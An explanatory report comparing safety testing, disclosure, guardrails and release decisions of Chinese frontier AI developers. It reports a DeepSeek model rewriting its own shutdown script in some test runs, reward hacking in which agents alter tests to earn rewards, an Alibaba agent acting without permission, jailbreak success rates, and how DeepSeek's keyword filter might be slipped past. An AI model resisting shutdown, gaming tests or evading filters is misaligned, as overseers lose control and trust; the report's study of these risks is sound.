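# Why Chinese frontier AI developers differ in their safety practices

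## The developers, and what counts as a safety practice

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models near the best available. The nine leading developers in China are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. All nine answer to the same national regulators. Before opening a chatbot to the Chinese public, each must complete filing, an assessment and registration procedure with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content. Yet they differ in how they test their models for danger, how much they publish about those tests, how their models respond to harmful requests, and whether they let outsiders download the finished model. These differences also matter abroad, because Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide. That count comes from China's industry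 ministry, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily.

### The nine companies

Four of the nine are large internet groups for which AI is one business among several. Alibaba runs online shops and a cloud-computing division, ByteDance owns TikTok, Tencent makes games and the messaging app WeChat, and Baidu runs a search engine. The other five are younger companies that depend mainly on their models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Z.ai and MiniMax have already sold shares to the public, according to *MiniMax不是慕容复*, an article on the business site 钛媒体. Alibaba is also a lead investor in Moonshot, one of the five younger companies, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on open AI models.

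The first thing to explain about each company is whether its best model has open weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it turns a question into an answer. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model through an app or an API, or it can publish them. An API lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) defines an open-weight model as one that anyone can download, run on their own computers, study and change. Chinese companies and newspapers usually call such models "open source", although in ordinary software that term implies more than publishing the weights.

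| Developer | Type of company | Main models | Best model open? | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud group | Qwen4 | No; smaller ones are | Cloud customers, programmers, app users |
| ByteDance | Social-media group | Doubao | No; separate Seed-OSS series is | Businesses and programmers on its cloud, app users |
| Tencent | Games and messaging group | Hunyuan | Open under strict licences (2025) | Users of its apps, cloud customers |
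| Baidu | Search company | ERNIE | Some flagships (2025) | Search users, cloud customers |
| DeepSeek | Start-up | DeepSeek-V4 | Yes | App users, programmers, firms running their own copies |
| Moonshot | Start-up | Kimi K3.1 | Yes | App users, programmers |
| Z.ai | Listed university spin-off | GLM | Yes (2025) | Businesses, programmers |
| MiniMax | Listed start-up | M4 | Promised, after safety evaluations | App users and programmers, many abroad |
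| StepFun | Start-up | Step | Yes (2025) | Programmers working with text, images and sound |

The entries with a year are the least certain, because companies change course quickly. Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun all began with closed models and switched to open ones after DeepSeek's R1 drew wide attention in January 2025, as Interconnects described that summer. Baidu made a similar switch.

Alibaba has recently moved the other way at the top of its range. It launched its flagship Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without releasing the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Less than three weeks later, it released the weights of a much smaller related model, which *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (TechNode, 2026) describes as a model for local use. ByteDance also divides its range. Its Doubao models serve more than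 1.1 million businesses and individual programmers through its cloud arm, according to *豆包2.1杀到生产现场* (纪, 2026). The open Seed-OSS series, mentioned in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), is a separate line.

### What outsiders can observe

A developer's safety posture is everything it does about the risks of its models. Outsiders can see only part of it, which falls into five categories: the tests the developer runs, the guardrails it builds, its models' results in tests run by others, its release decisions, and its internal organisation.

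Most of what is known about a developer's own tests comes from the model card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its abilities, tests and limits. Developers vary widely in how much they publish there. DeepSeek promised to disclose more in a 12-page policy on "systemic risk" that it posted on 3 December 2026. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that the policy requires every general-purpose release to come with a model card that summarises the test results, including those of outside testers, and explains the decision to release.

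Guardrails are measures, in the model or in the service around it, that stop the model from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. An outsider can test them by sending requests. Outside testers such as CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, do this systematically. In July 2025 CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai and put nine of them in its medium-risk class, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT anonymises most of the results it reports, so readers can often learn more from them about Chinese models in general than about any one company.

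Release decisions are the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a model's weights are available for download. Internal organisation is the hardest. DeepSeek's policy mentions an ethics committee of at least seven people, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, but this list doesn't show how often the committee has stopped anything. Job advertisements offer a less polished view, because a company that wants to hire has to describe the work. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) uses them to infer the strategies of Chinese labs.

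The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) divides the subject differently, grading companies under six headings: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing and public messaging. It counts a company's public statements as well as its conduct. There is a case for giving more weight to conduct when assessing the Chinese developers, since many of them publish little.

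A company's silence is weak evidence in any case, because the company may have run a test and kept the result private for commercial reasons, out of caution towards regulators, or because nobody asked. The public record can also be haphazard. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy, which sets out a three-tier system for deciding which models the company may give away, was gone from its website the day after it appeared. Reporters worked from copies that other people had saved, and anyone who checked the website only on 4 December would have missed the policy.

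### Content safety and severe risk

"Safety" in China covers two different concerns. Content safety means preventing output that is illegal or politically forbidden, or that harms users, such as abuse or discrimination. Severe risk means the risk of large-scale harm from advanced models, either because they help people with weapons or cyberattacks or because humans lose control of them.

Three Chinese developers subject to the same content safety rules have restricted their models' answers to different degrees. In 2025 the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, asked a model from each, "can you recommend any Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs?" This is an innocent request in most countries, but a set of sample test questions that accompanies a Chinese standard treats efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as "undermining national unity". Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and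 a version of DeepSeek's R1 named no programmes and gave stock replies about the government's care for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some and also praised official initiatives.

Asking how to alter a virus so that it spreads more easily between people is an example of a severe-risk request, because a correct answer would be dangerous in any country. DeepSeek's policy covers four areas of severe risk: help with large-scale cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, and systems that drift from their goals and escape human control. Loss of control can begin without a harmful request, since a model might take a harmful step in the middle of an ordinary task.

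The two concerns overlap somewhat. Mass manipulation, for example, also worries the officials who police online opinion. But evidence about one concern rarely applies to the other. A filter for sensitive political topics is not designed to catch questions about virology, so a model that deflects every question about Xinjiang may still answer a virology question in full.

The two are easy to confuse because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Official texts use it for matters ranging from chatbot behavior to the survival of the state. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Z.ai, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*; the English version uses the phrase "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers have similar views on safeguards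 against catastrophe. The China Media Project objected that ten of the signatories had also contributed to the CAC's 2025 standards, which list violations of "core socialist values" first among 31 risks.

Both sides have a point, because the word has both meanings. A Chinese "AI safety" document can cover anything from preventing engineered pandemics to censorship. ChinAI avoids choosing between the meanings by translating the term as "safety/security". Checking which risks a document lists is a more reliable way to tell what it covers.

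### Where a guardrail can sit

Developers can put guardrails in four places, and the choice matters a great deal once weights are open.

The earliest safety measure a developer can take is to remove dangerous material from the training data before the model learns from it. Stan reported that for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba kept data on defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and removed data that would improve the model's ability to attack. The two kinds of data are hard to separate, since an attacker also begins by finding a flaw.

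The next practice is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Alibaba gave Qwen4-Max extra safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Filters run in the service around the model. A common type is the guard model, a separate and usually smaller model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe so that the service can block the unsafe ones. Finally, access limits restrict who may use the model and how much. A developer can check customers' identities, close the accounts of people who misuse the service, or release the model to a small group first. Alibaba, for example, opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max five days before the full launch.

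Someone who downloads a model's weights gets whatever safeguards the developer built into the model, but not the filters and access limits on the developer's servers. DeepSeek acknowledges this in its policy and therefore requires tests of every model it plans to open with the service's filters switched off. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports a test by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. The higher rate applies to people who run the downloaded weights without adding filters of their own.

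Refusal training stays in the weights when a developer shares them, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further to comply with requests it used to refuse. Data removal is harder to reverse because a new user would have to find the missing knowledge and put it back, though a determined user with good material may manage it. A licence that forbids harmful use also comes with the weights. It gives the developer a legal claim against people who break its terms, but no way to stop them.

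For models that match or beat the strongest open model of the day but fall short of the world's best, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release. It will also consider releasing these models in stages, first to a limited group of users or through its own service, with the weights to follow. Tests of a company's hosted chatbot and of its downloaded model measure different things, so a ranking of companies that mixes the two can mislead.

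### Six candidate causes

Four of these companies, all regulated by the same government, took different approaches to releasing model weights in late 2026. By late November, Moonshot had published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was then the largest open model in the world, according to People's Daily. Alibaba kept its flagship closed. DeepSeek wrote down conditions under which it would withhold weights. MiniMax launched M4 through its own services in early December and said it would release the weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hoped to finish within weeks, as TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reported.

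National rules alone therefore cannot explain the differences. They may still partly explain them if they affect some companies more than others, and a rule about public chatbots does affect a company with a mass-market app more than one that sells coding tools to foreign programmers. This report considers six possible causes.

China's content rules oblige developers to control what their public services produce, and may push those with the largest audiences to build the most filters. Policy on severe risks is newer and relies more on voluntary commitments, so a company's response may depend on how close it is to the institutes that write them. Open-weight release lets people run a model without the developer's service filters, which could lead the developer either to build more safety into the model or to hold its best model back. Foreign markets bring overseas customers, foreign law and,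 for companies with listed shares, investors who expect to hear about risks. Companies that struggle to get enough chips to train their models may have less computing power left for safety work. Leadership and organisation may determine a company's practices, through what the founders believe about AI risk and whether anyone on the staff has the authority to delay a launch.

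## What each developer discloses about safety

What these developers publish is the easiest part of their safety practices to compare. Two organisations tried to measure the differences in 2026. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, counted published safety results for models from all nine developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai alongside six Western companies.

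### Counting published results

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that the nine developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to 31 of them (3.6%). Only nine models (1.1%) had a result available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report on the study.

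According to Antipov's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), published on the Russian site SecurityLab, SemiAnalysis accepted only specific published results on harmful answers, ways around a model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. Each result also had to be for a particular version of a model. A company policy on AI risk would therefore not count, however detailed, and neither would a research paper on safety methods that gave no results for a released model. The 813 blanks and 31 matches leave 13 other releases, whose developers presumably published something about safety that did not meet these criteria.

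Antipov reported that developers published the results for 16 models after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. The nine early results and 16 late ones add up to 25, so the timing of the other six is unclear. A six-week delay matters most for open-weight models, because by then people are running their own copies and the developer can't recall them.

The nine documents that were ready at launch were also thin. Only four described behavioural safety, which is how the model responds to requests that call for care. Three contained tests of cyberattack or biological capabilities, and the evaluation note for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm. Publishing such a note doesn't prove that a model has strong guardrails. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber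 capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards against misuse, although they work for Anthropic, a competitor.

Antipov calls reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, the most noticeable gap because 93% of them have no published result. About 7% do have one, which is roughly twice the share for all releases. The developers seem to disclose somewhat more about their more advanced models, though still very little.

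### Why the count is not a ranking

SemiAnalysis also broke the figures down by company, with the five start-ups taken together.

| Developer | Releases | With a published safety result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 238 | 7 | 2.9% |
| Tencent | 133 | 1 | 0.8% |
| ByteDance | 120 | 2 | 1.7% |
| Baidu | 49 | 1 | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
| All nine | 857 | 31 | 3.6% |

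The start-ups made 37% of the releases and published 65% of the results, but the numbers are too small and uneven to show that small AI companies are more open about safety than large internet groups. One more report from Tencent would double its rate. The start-ups' 20 results might come mostly from one or two companies, in which case the other three or four could disclose as little as Tencent.

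The unit of counting is a bigger problem. Developers often publish a model in several sizes, and counting each size as a release gives a larger denominator to companies that offer more sizes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Alibaba's 238 releases belong to 40 model families, while the start-ups offer fewer sizes, so their 317 releases belong to 200. If a family counts as covered once any member has a result, and every result falls in a different family, Alibaba's seven results raise its rate from 2.9% to 17.5%, while the start-ups' 20 results raise theirs from 6.3% to only 10%. But if all seven of Alibaba's results concern different sizes of a single model, its rate by family is one in 40, or 2.5%, well below the start-ups' 10%.

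Neither counting by model family nor counting by release is obviously right. Counting by family gives a developer credit for small models it may never have tested, and these can refuse harmful requests less reliably than larger models in the same family. Counting by release gives a minor variant that hardly anyone uses the same weight as a flagship with millions of users.

The count also pools almost six years, so a company that published nothing in 2022 but began publishing regularly in 2026 would still have a low rate. A single refusal score counts as much as a long report on biological weapons, whether the result was good or bad. All nine companies are Chinese, so the count can't show whether 3.6% is low by international standards. Applying the same rule to every small model from Google or Meta might also produce a low figure.

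The count shows that none of the nine routinely publishes safety results with its models. Even if all 20 of the start-ups' results came from one company, publishing them would be its normal practice only if it had released very few models.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute relied on expert judgement instead of counting. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains up to 3 June 2026. They drew on model cards, research papers, news reports and benchmark results, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven specialists in AI research and governance then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They graded the companies against fixed standards rather than against one another, and each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six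 domain grades to get an overall score on the US grade-point scale, where an F is worth 0, a C 2.0 and an A 4.0.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
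| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

All three Chinese companies are far behind the leading American ones, but Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than xAI, Elon Musk's American AI company. Even DeepSeek scored higher than Mistral, the leading European developer.

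Z.ai's lead over Alibaba is too small to mean anything. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, one reviewer raising one grade from D to D+ would have moved a company's score by about 0.007. Not all of them did, so a single changed grade would have a larger effect and might well reverse the order. DeepSeek's lower score is more reliable, because the company did no better than the other two in any domain and worse in three.

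The letters also hide some differences because they round the reviewers' averages down. Z.ai's six letters would average 0.57 if each stood for its exact value, but its score is 0.88. An F in the table can therefore mean that some reviewers gave a better grade.

### What the grades rest on

The risk assessment grades depend on whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and describes how. The institute's evidence covers DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. On biological and chemical weapons, the institute found nothing from DeepSeek or Alibaba. For Z.ai, it recorded that the released version of GLM-5 had gone through the final round of safety evaluations, but it found no details of them.

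The Future of Life Institute again found nothing from DeepSeek or Alibaba on cyberattacks. Z.ai had published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The institute gave no credit for this as a risk assessment because Z.ai presented the score as a measure of ability. A developer could report the same score in a risk assessment, but would also have to explain what score would be worrying and what it would do in response.

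Meta's report on its model Muse Spark gives an example of such an explanation. Meta concluded that without safeguards the model reached its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and that the safeguards it had added reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Readers may disagree, but they can see what Meta decided and roughly why. Even so, Meta earned only a D+ for risk assessment. The reviewers complained that none of the nine companies had tested its flagship model in human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its tests.

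A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. None of the three Chinese companies had published one by June, and neither had Mistral. Z.ai and Alibaba received a little credit in this domain for their dedicated safety teams. Companies without a framework could also receive credit for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed these as "generic and used only as a reference". DeepSeek's F in this domain is now partly out of date because DeepSeek posted its policy on systemic risk six months after the cutoff.

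Existential safety covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Six of the nine companies, including Meta, failed this category, so the results do little to distinguish Chinese developers from one another or from their Western competitors.

The governance grades are harder to interpret. Three of the four indicators in this domain concern whistleblowing, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Some reviewers thought there was little to evaluate at DeepSeek and Z.ai, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. Alibaba received a slightly better grade than either, even though reviewers cited a documented case of it retaliating against an employee who reported a sexual assault.

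None of the three Chinese companies had published its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model before a user types anything. They also had not published behaviour specifications, which describe how a developer wants its model to act. Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, three of the six Western companies, had also published neither. Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer the institute's survey, which asked about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of new models, and safety teams. Reviewers called Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some useful measures for responding to incidents and reducing the risks of using models internally.

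On current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba did much better. This domain relies more heavily on models' results in safety benchmarks designed by other organisations and on the record of real incidents. Both companies earned a C-, slightly below the C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta's D-. Reviewers described Alibaba's benchmark results as stronger than expected and praised it for disclosing its models' tendencies towards misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour the developer did not intend. They also thought Alibaba had properly handled an incident in which one of its AI agents acted without permission. DeepSeek performed poorly on the benchmarks.

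The index distinguishes the Chinese companies from Anthropic more clearly than it distinguishes them from one another. The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek two identically worded main recommendations: publish a safety framework and governance structure, and do more proactive safety research instead of leaving the matter to the government. It did not grade the other six developers, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun. Of the two measures, only the SemiAnalysis count covers them, and it doesn't give separate figures for the last three.

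### Do these measures reward Western paperwork?

In February 2026, as Chinese developers prepared a round of launches for the Lunar New Year, industry insiders in China objected to this kind of comparison. They argued that Chinese companies were reducing AI risks in their own way and that critics should not judge them by Western standards. The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* reported that the insiders stressed the importance of cultural context.

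The index partly supports this objection. Half of its ten indicators on information sharing concern voluntary cooperation: reporting to a G7 process, signing the EU's code of practice, signing the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, answering the institute's own survey, and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. China is not in the G7, and a company that sells mainly to Chinese customers has little reason to sign a European code. An American reviewer would also expect to find a whistleblowing policy, which a Chinese executive might never have considered publishing.

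American companies also have a legal reason to publish. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to release summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they launch a new frontier model, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Chinese companies deal more with regulators and less with the public. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this may partly explain why they make so few voluntary safety commitments. It gave reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain so they could take this into account. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

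If missing documentation were the main reason for the low scores, Chinese companies should do relatively better where the grade depends less on it, and Z.ai and Alibaba do. Google DeepMind leads Z.ai by 1.13 points overall, but the gap between their letter grades on current harms is worth only 0.3. The overall scores therefore probably make Z.ai's and Alibaba's models look worse, relative to Western ones, than they behave. The argument is much weaker for DeepSeek. Its D- on current harms is better than its failing grades elsewhere but still poor, and part of that grade comes from benchmarks that required no documents from the company.

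The results for Western companies also count against a purely cultural explanation. Mistral, a European company with no published safety framework, came last. xAI had published a framework and described some tests of biological and cyber capabilities, but reviewers also considered its record of real harm, and largely for that reason it finished below Z.ai and Alibaba.

Cultural context also matters more for content safety than for severe risk. A Chinese model may score lower on a benchmark written in California because it follows Chinese norms on religion, sex or politics, but the three companies had published least about severe risk.

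Chinese developers do at least some testing of their models that goes unpublished. Filing involves a security assessment before launch, and the authorities don't publish the results. Companies may also run tests for their own use, and both China Economic Review and Antipov acknowledge that SemiAnalysis could not have seen these. Even so, Antipov's headline says China is throwing out its safety rules to beat Silicon Valley, and a count of publications can't support that claim.

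Outsiders who have only the published results can't tell from a low publication rate how much testing developers did. Developers that tested 4% of their models and published 90% of the results would have a publication rate of 3.6%, and so would developers that tested 90% of their models and published 4% of the results.

Chinese developers' unpublished tests probably cover content safety more than severe risk. When the Future of Life Institute reviewed Chinese law, it found no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI, so the mandatory assessments mostly cover other things, above all content. After the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concluded that China's leading labs generally treat safety as a compliance requirement rather than a research priority. A company with that attitude would test more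 thoroughly for what the regulator asks about than for other risks. This is an inference about the industry and may be wrong about any one company.

China produces more safety research than the count of model releases would suggest. In 2023 Chinese researchers published only about two safety papers a month, but by the middle of 2026 the monthly figure had reached 50 to 60, according to a Concordia AI database cited in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, puts the figure for the United States and other English-speaking countries at between 50 and a few hundred. These papers show that China has people who know how to run safety tests, but not that a developer ran them on a particular model before releasing it.

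Commercial secrecy is a weak reason for publishing nothing. A developer can report which risks it tested for, who did the testing and what it decided, while leaving out dangerous test questions and the details of its training methods. Meta did roughly this for Muse Spark, and DeepSeek's December policy would require something similar for the company's own releases.

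## The guardrails developers build

A few technical documents describe the developers' safeguards in enough detail to show how they work. The most detailed is *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a Nature paper that explains how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 and includes a safety report with test results. Alibaba has documented Qwen3Guard, a set of guard models that anyone can download. DeepSeek's documents on its newer V4 models contain much less about safety.

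### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 grew out of an experiment called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a model that had learned only to continue text and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers in the right format, but not for refusing dangerous requests.

DeepSeek trained R1 itself in more stages. It started with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and then ran reinforcement learning. Next, it trained the model on more worked examples, including writing and other everyday tasks, and ran a final round of reinforcement learning. According to Guo and colleagues, this final round was meant to make the model harmless, as well as more helpful and better at reasoning.

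DeepSeek doesn't claim that R1's safety training is robust. It warns that users can get a plan for making explosives from R1 by using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. R1's stronger reasoning would make such a plan more practical. DeepSeek also acknowledges that users can remove the protections through further training.

### A filter in two steps

DeepSeek therefore runs a filter, which it calls a risk control system, around its own chatbot. After each exchange, software checks the user's message against a list of keywords that often appear in risky conversations. Exchanges with no match get no further review. For the rest, the system puts the user's question and R1's answer into a fixed review prompt and sends it to V3, another DeepSeek model. V3 writes a short analysis and lists the numbers of any safety standards that the answer breaks, or −1 if it breaks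 none. The system then decides whether to retract the exchange.

The review prompt contains 11 standards covering very different concerns. One forbids advice on hacking or on making weapons, drugs or controlled biochemicals. Another requires answers to follow local laws and policies. Others forbid explaining how to get around network restrictions, predicting earthquakes or stock market crashes, and promising things a chatbot can't do, such as phoning the user. The same filter therefore addresses content safety and, to a smaller extent, severe risk.

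The keyword list keeps costs down because V3 reads only the flagged conversations. DeepSeek chose V3 as the reviewer to balance effectiveness against efficiency. But DeepSeek checks only the user's message against the list, not R1's answer, so a harmful request that contains no listed words would never reach V3. The review also happens after R1 has answered. The word "retract" suggests that a user may see a dangerous answer long enough to take a screenshot before it disappears.

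### Results with and without the filter

DeepSeek measured the filter's effect with its own test set. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 topics and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled each answer safe, unsafe or a refusal, and DeepSeek found that these labels agreed with human judgement in more than 95% of a sample. For a second test, DeepSeek attached the questions to jailbreak prompts drawn at random from a collection of 2,232.

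| Model | Unsafe | Refused | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, no filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1, with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3, no filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3, with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
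| o1 (OpenAI) | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

On ordinary questions, the filter cut R1's unsafe answers by about two-thirds. The share of safe, informative answers also fell, from 69.2% to 64.2%, so some of the new refusals replaced good answers.

The filter made a much larger difference on jailbroken questions, where it cut R1's rate of unsafe answers from 86% to 4%. The filtered service did better on these than on plain questions. One likely reason is that jailbreak prompts contain a lot of suspicious wording for the keyword list to match, and the review prompt instructs V3 to watch for manipulation. DeepSeek's test may also have been easy for the filter, because the jailbreaks were added to the original questions and left any telltale words in place. An attacker who put the question into code or slang might get past the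 keyword list more often.

In the main text of their paper, Guo and colleagues call R1's built-in safety moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. The comparison holds for plain questions, where the two models' unsafe rates differ by about three points, and for a 50-language version of the test, where unfiltered R1 scored 74.2% and GPT-4o 75.2%. It doesn't hold for jailbreaks, where R1's unsafe rate was almost three times as high.

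In its safety report, DeepSeek attributes the weak jailbreak results of open models to the missing filter, since people who run their own copies usually don't have one. The table only partly supports this. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is also an open model, yet its unsafe rate under jailbreak was slightly lower than GPT-4o's. DeepSeek treated other companies' results as including any filters those companies use, which may have helped Qwen. V3 also did much better than R1, although DeepSeek built both on the same base model. R1's later training seems to have made it unusually easy to jailbreak.

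The choice of topic also matters. DeepSeek says R1 handles questions about illegal and criminal behaviour exceptionally well, but this is true only with the filter on, when 6.6% of its answers were unsafe. Without the filter, 28.9% were unsafe, a worse result than for discrimination or ethics. The test is also mostly about content safety. Its 28 topics include cybercrime, violence and threats to national security, but also gambling, marriage ethics and academic cheating, and none is specifically about biological weapons or loss of human control.

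DeepSeek also reported results on six public benchmarks. R1 averaged 95.0 out of 100 with the filter and 85.9 without it. The whole difference comes from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, because DeepSeek published no separate unfiltered scores for the other five benchmarks. R1 scored 89.3 on HarmBench with the filter and 35.0 without it. DeepSeek traced the low score to copyright questions in particular. For example, R1 supplied the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when a tester asked for them.

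More worryingly, the unfiltered HarmBench score rose from 35.0 to 58.0 when the testers hid R1's reasoning and judged only the final answer. R1 evidently put harmful material into its reasoning in many cases where the final answer was acceptable. A service that shows users the reasoning, as DeepSeek's chatbot does, has to filter that text too.

### What the V4 documents leave out

DeepSeek recommended in 2025 that anyone offering R1 to the public add a similar filter. Its documents for V4, released in April 2026, contain no such safety chapter. The eight-page model card that DeepSeek (2026) published with V4 covers the model's design, licence, intended uses and data sources, but gives no safety results. DeepSeek says it screens personal information out of the training data, but the card doesn't mention removing dangerous knowledge.

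The card does show a legal difference between the two ways of using V4. Customers who send requests to DeepSeek's servers must accept its terms of service, while people who download the weights get them under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence that places no limits on harmful use.

The much longer technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), explains the training in detail. DeepSeek filtered out web pages of bulk machine-generated text, since training on too much of it can make a model worse. It then trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, and used more than ten of them to teach a single final model. The chapters on data, later training and evaluation describe neither refusal training nor a safety test. They do include a survey of 85 DeepSeek employees about V4's coding and a test of office tasks, such as drafting a joint marketing plan for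 two organizations.

DeepSeek may still have trained V4 to refuse dangerous requests. For tasks without a single correct answer, it had a model grade V4's responses against written criteria, which could easily have included refusal. One of the teacher models could also have been a safety specialist, but *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't give enough detail to check either possibility.

The contrast with R1 may be partly because DeepSeek published the R1 paper in Nature, where outside reviewers can ask for missing information, whereas a company decides alone what goes into its technical reports. If so, the R1 safety report is a poor guide to what DeepSeek discloses voluntarily.

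The hosted V4 service has guardrails, and Concordia AI's shutdown-script test compared the model with and without them. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek commissioned the work for a fee agreed in advance but did not review or revise the findings. Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026) reported that the test found gains but also safeguards that users can bypass.

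### Reward hacking

DeepSeek has published more about reward hacking, a problem that arises when it trains agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In reward hacking, an agent earns its training reward without doing the intended work. For example, a coding agent that is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests might alter the tests. Training then reinforces the cheating as it would honest work, and the agent may also cheat on real tasks.

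A model's training method seems to greatly affect how often it exploits loopholes in its tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two DeepSeek models, V3, which was trained mainly on worked examples, and R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone. On the same tasks in the same test environment, V3 exploited loopholes in about 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models share a base, but their later training differed in several ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. Models from OpenAI and Google showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o exploited loopholes in 0.9% of cases, and its reasoning model o1 did so in 6.8%.

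To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek relied on rewards that are hard to fake. Simple rules checked the model's answers, or another model compared them with a known correct answer. This works for mathematics problems but not for long computer tasks, where the agent can change its environment and no answer key covers every step.

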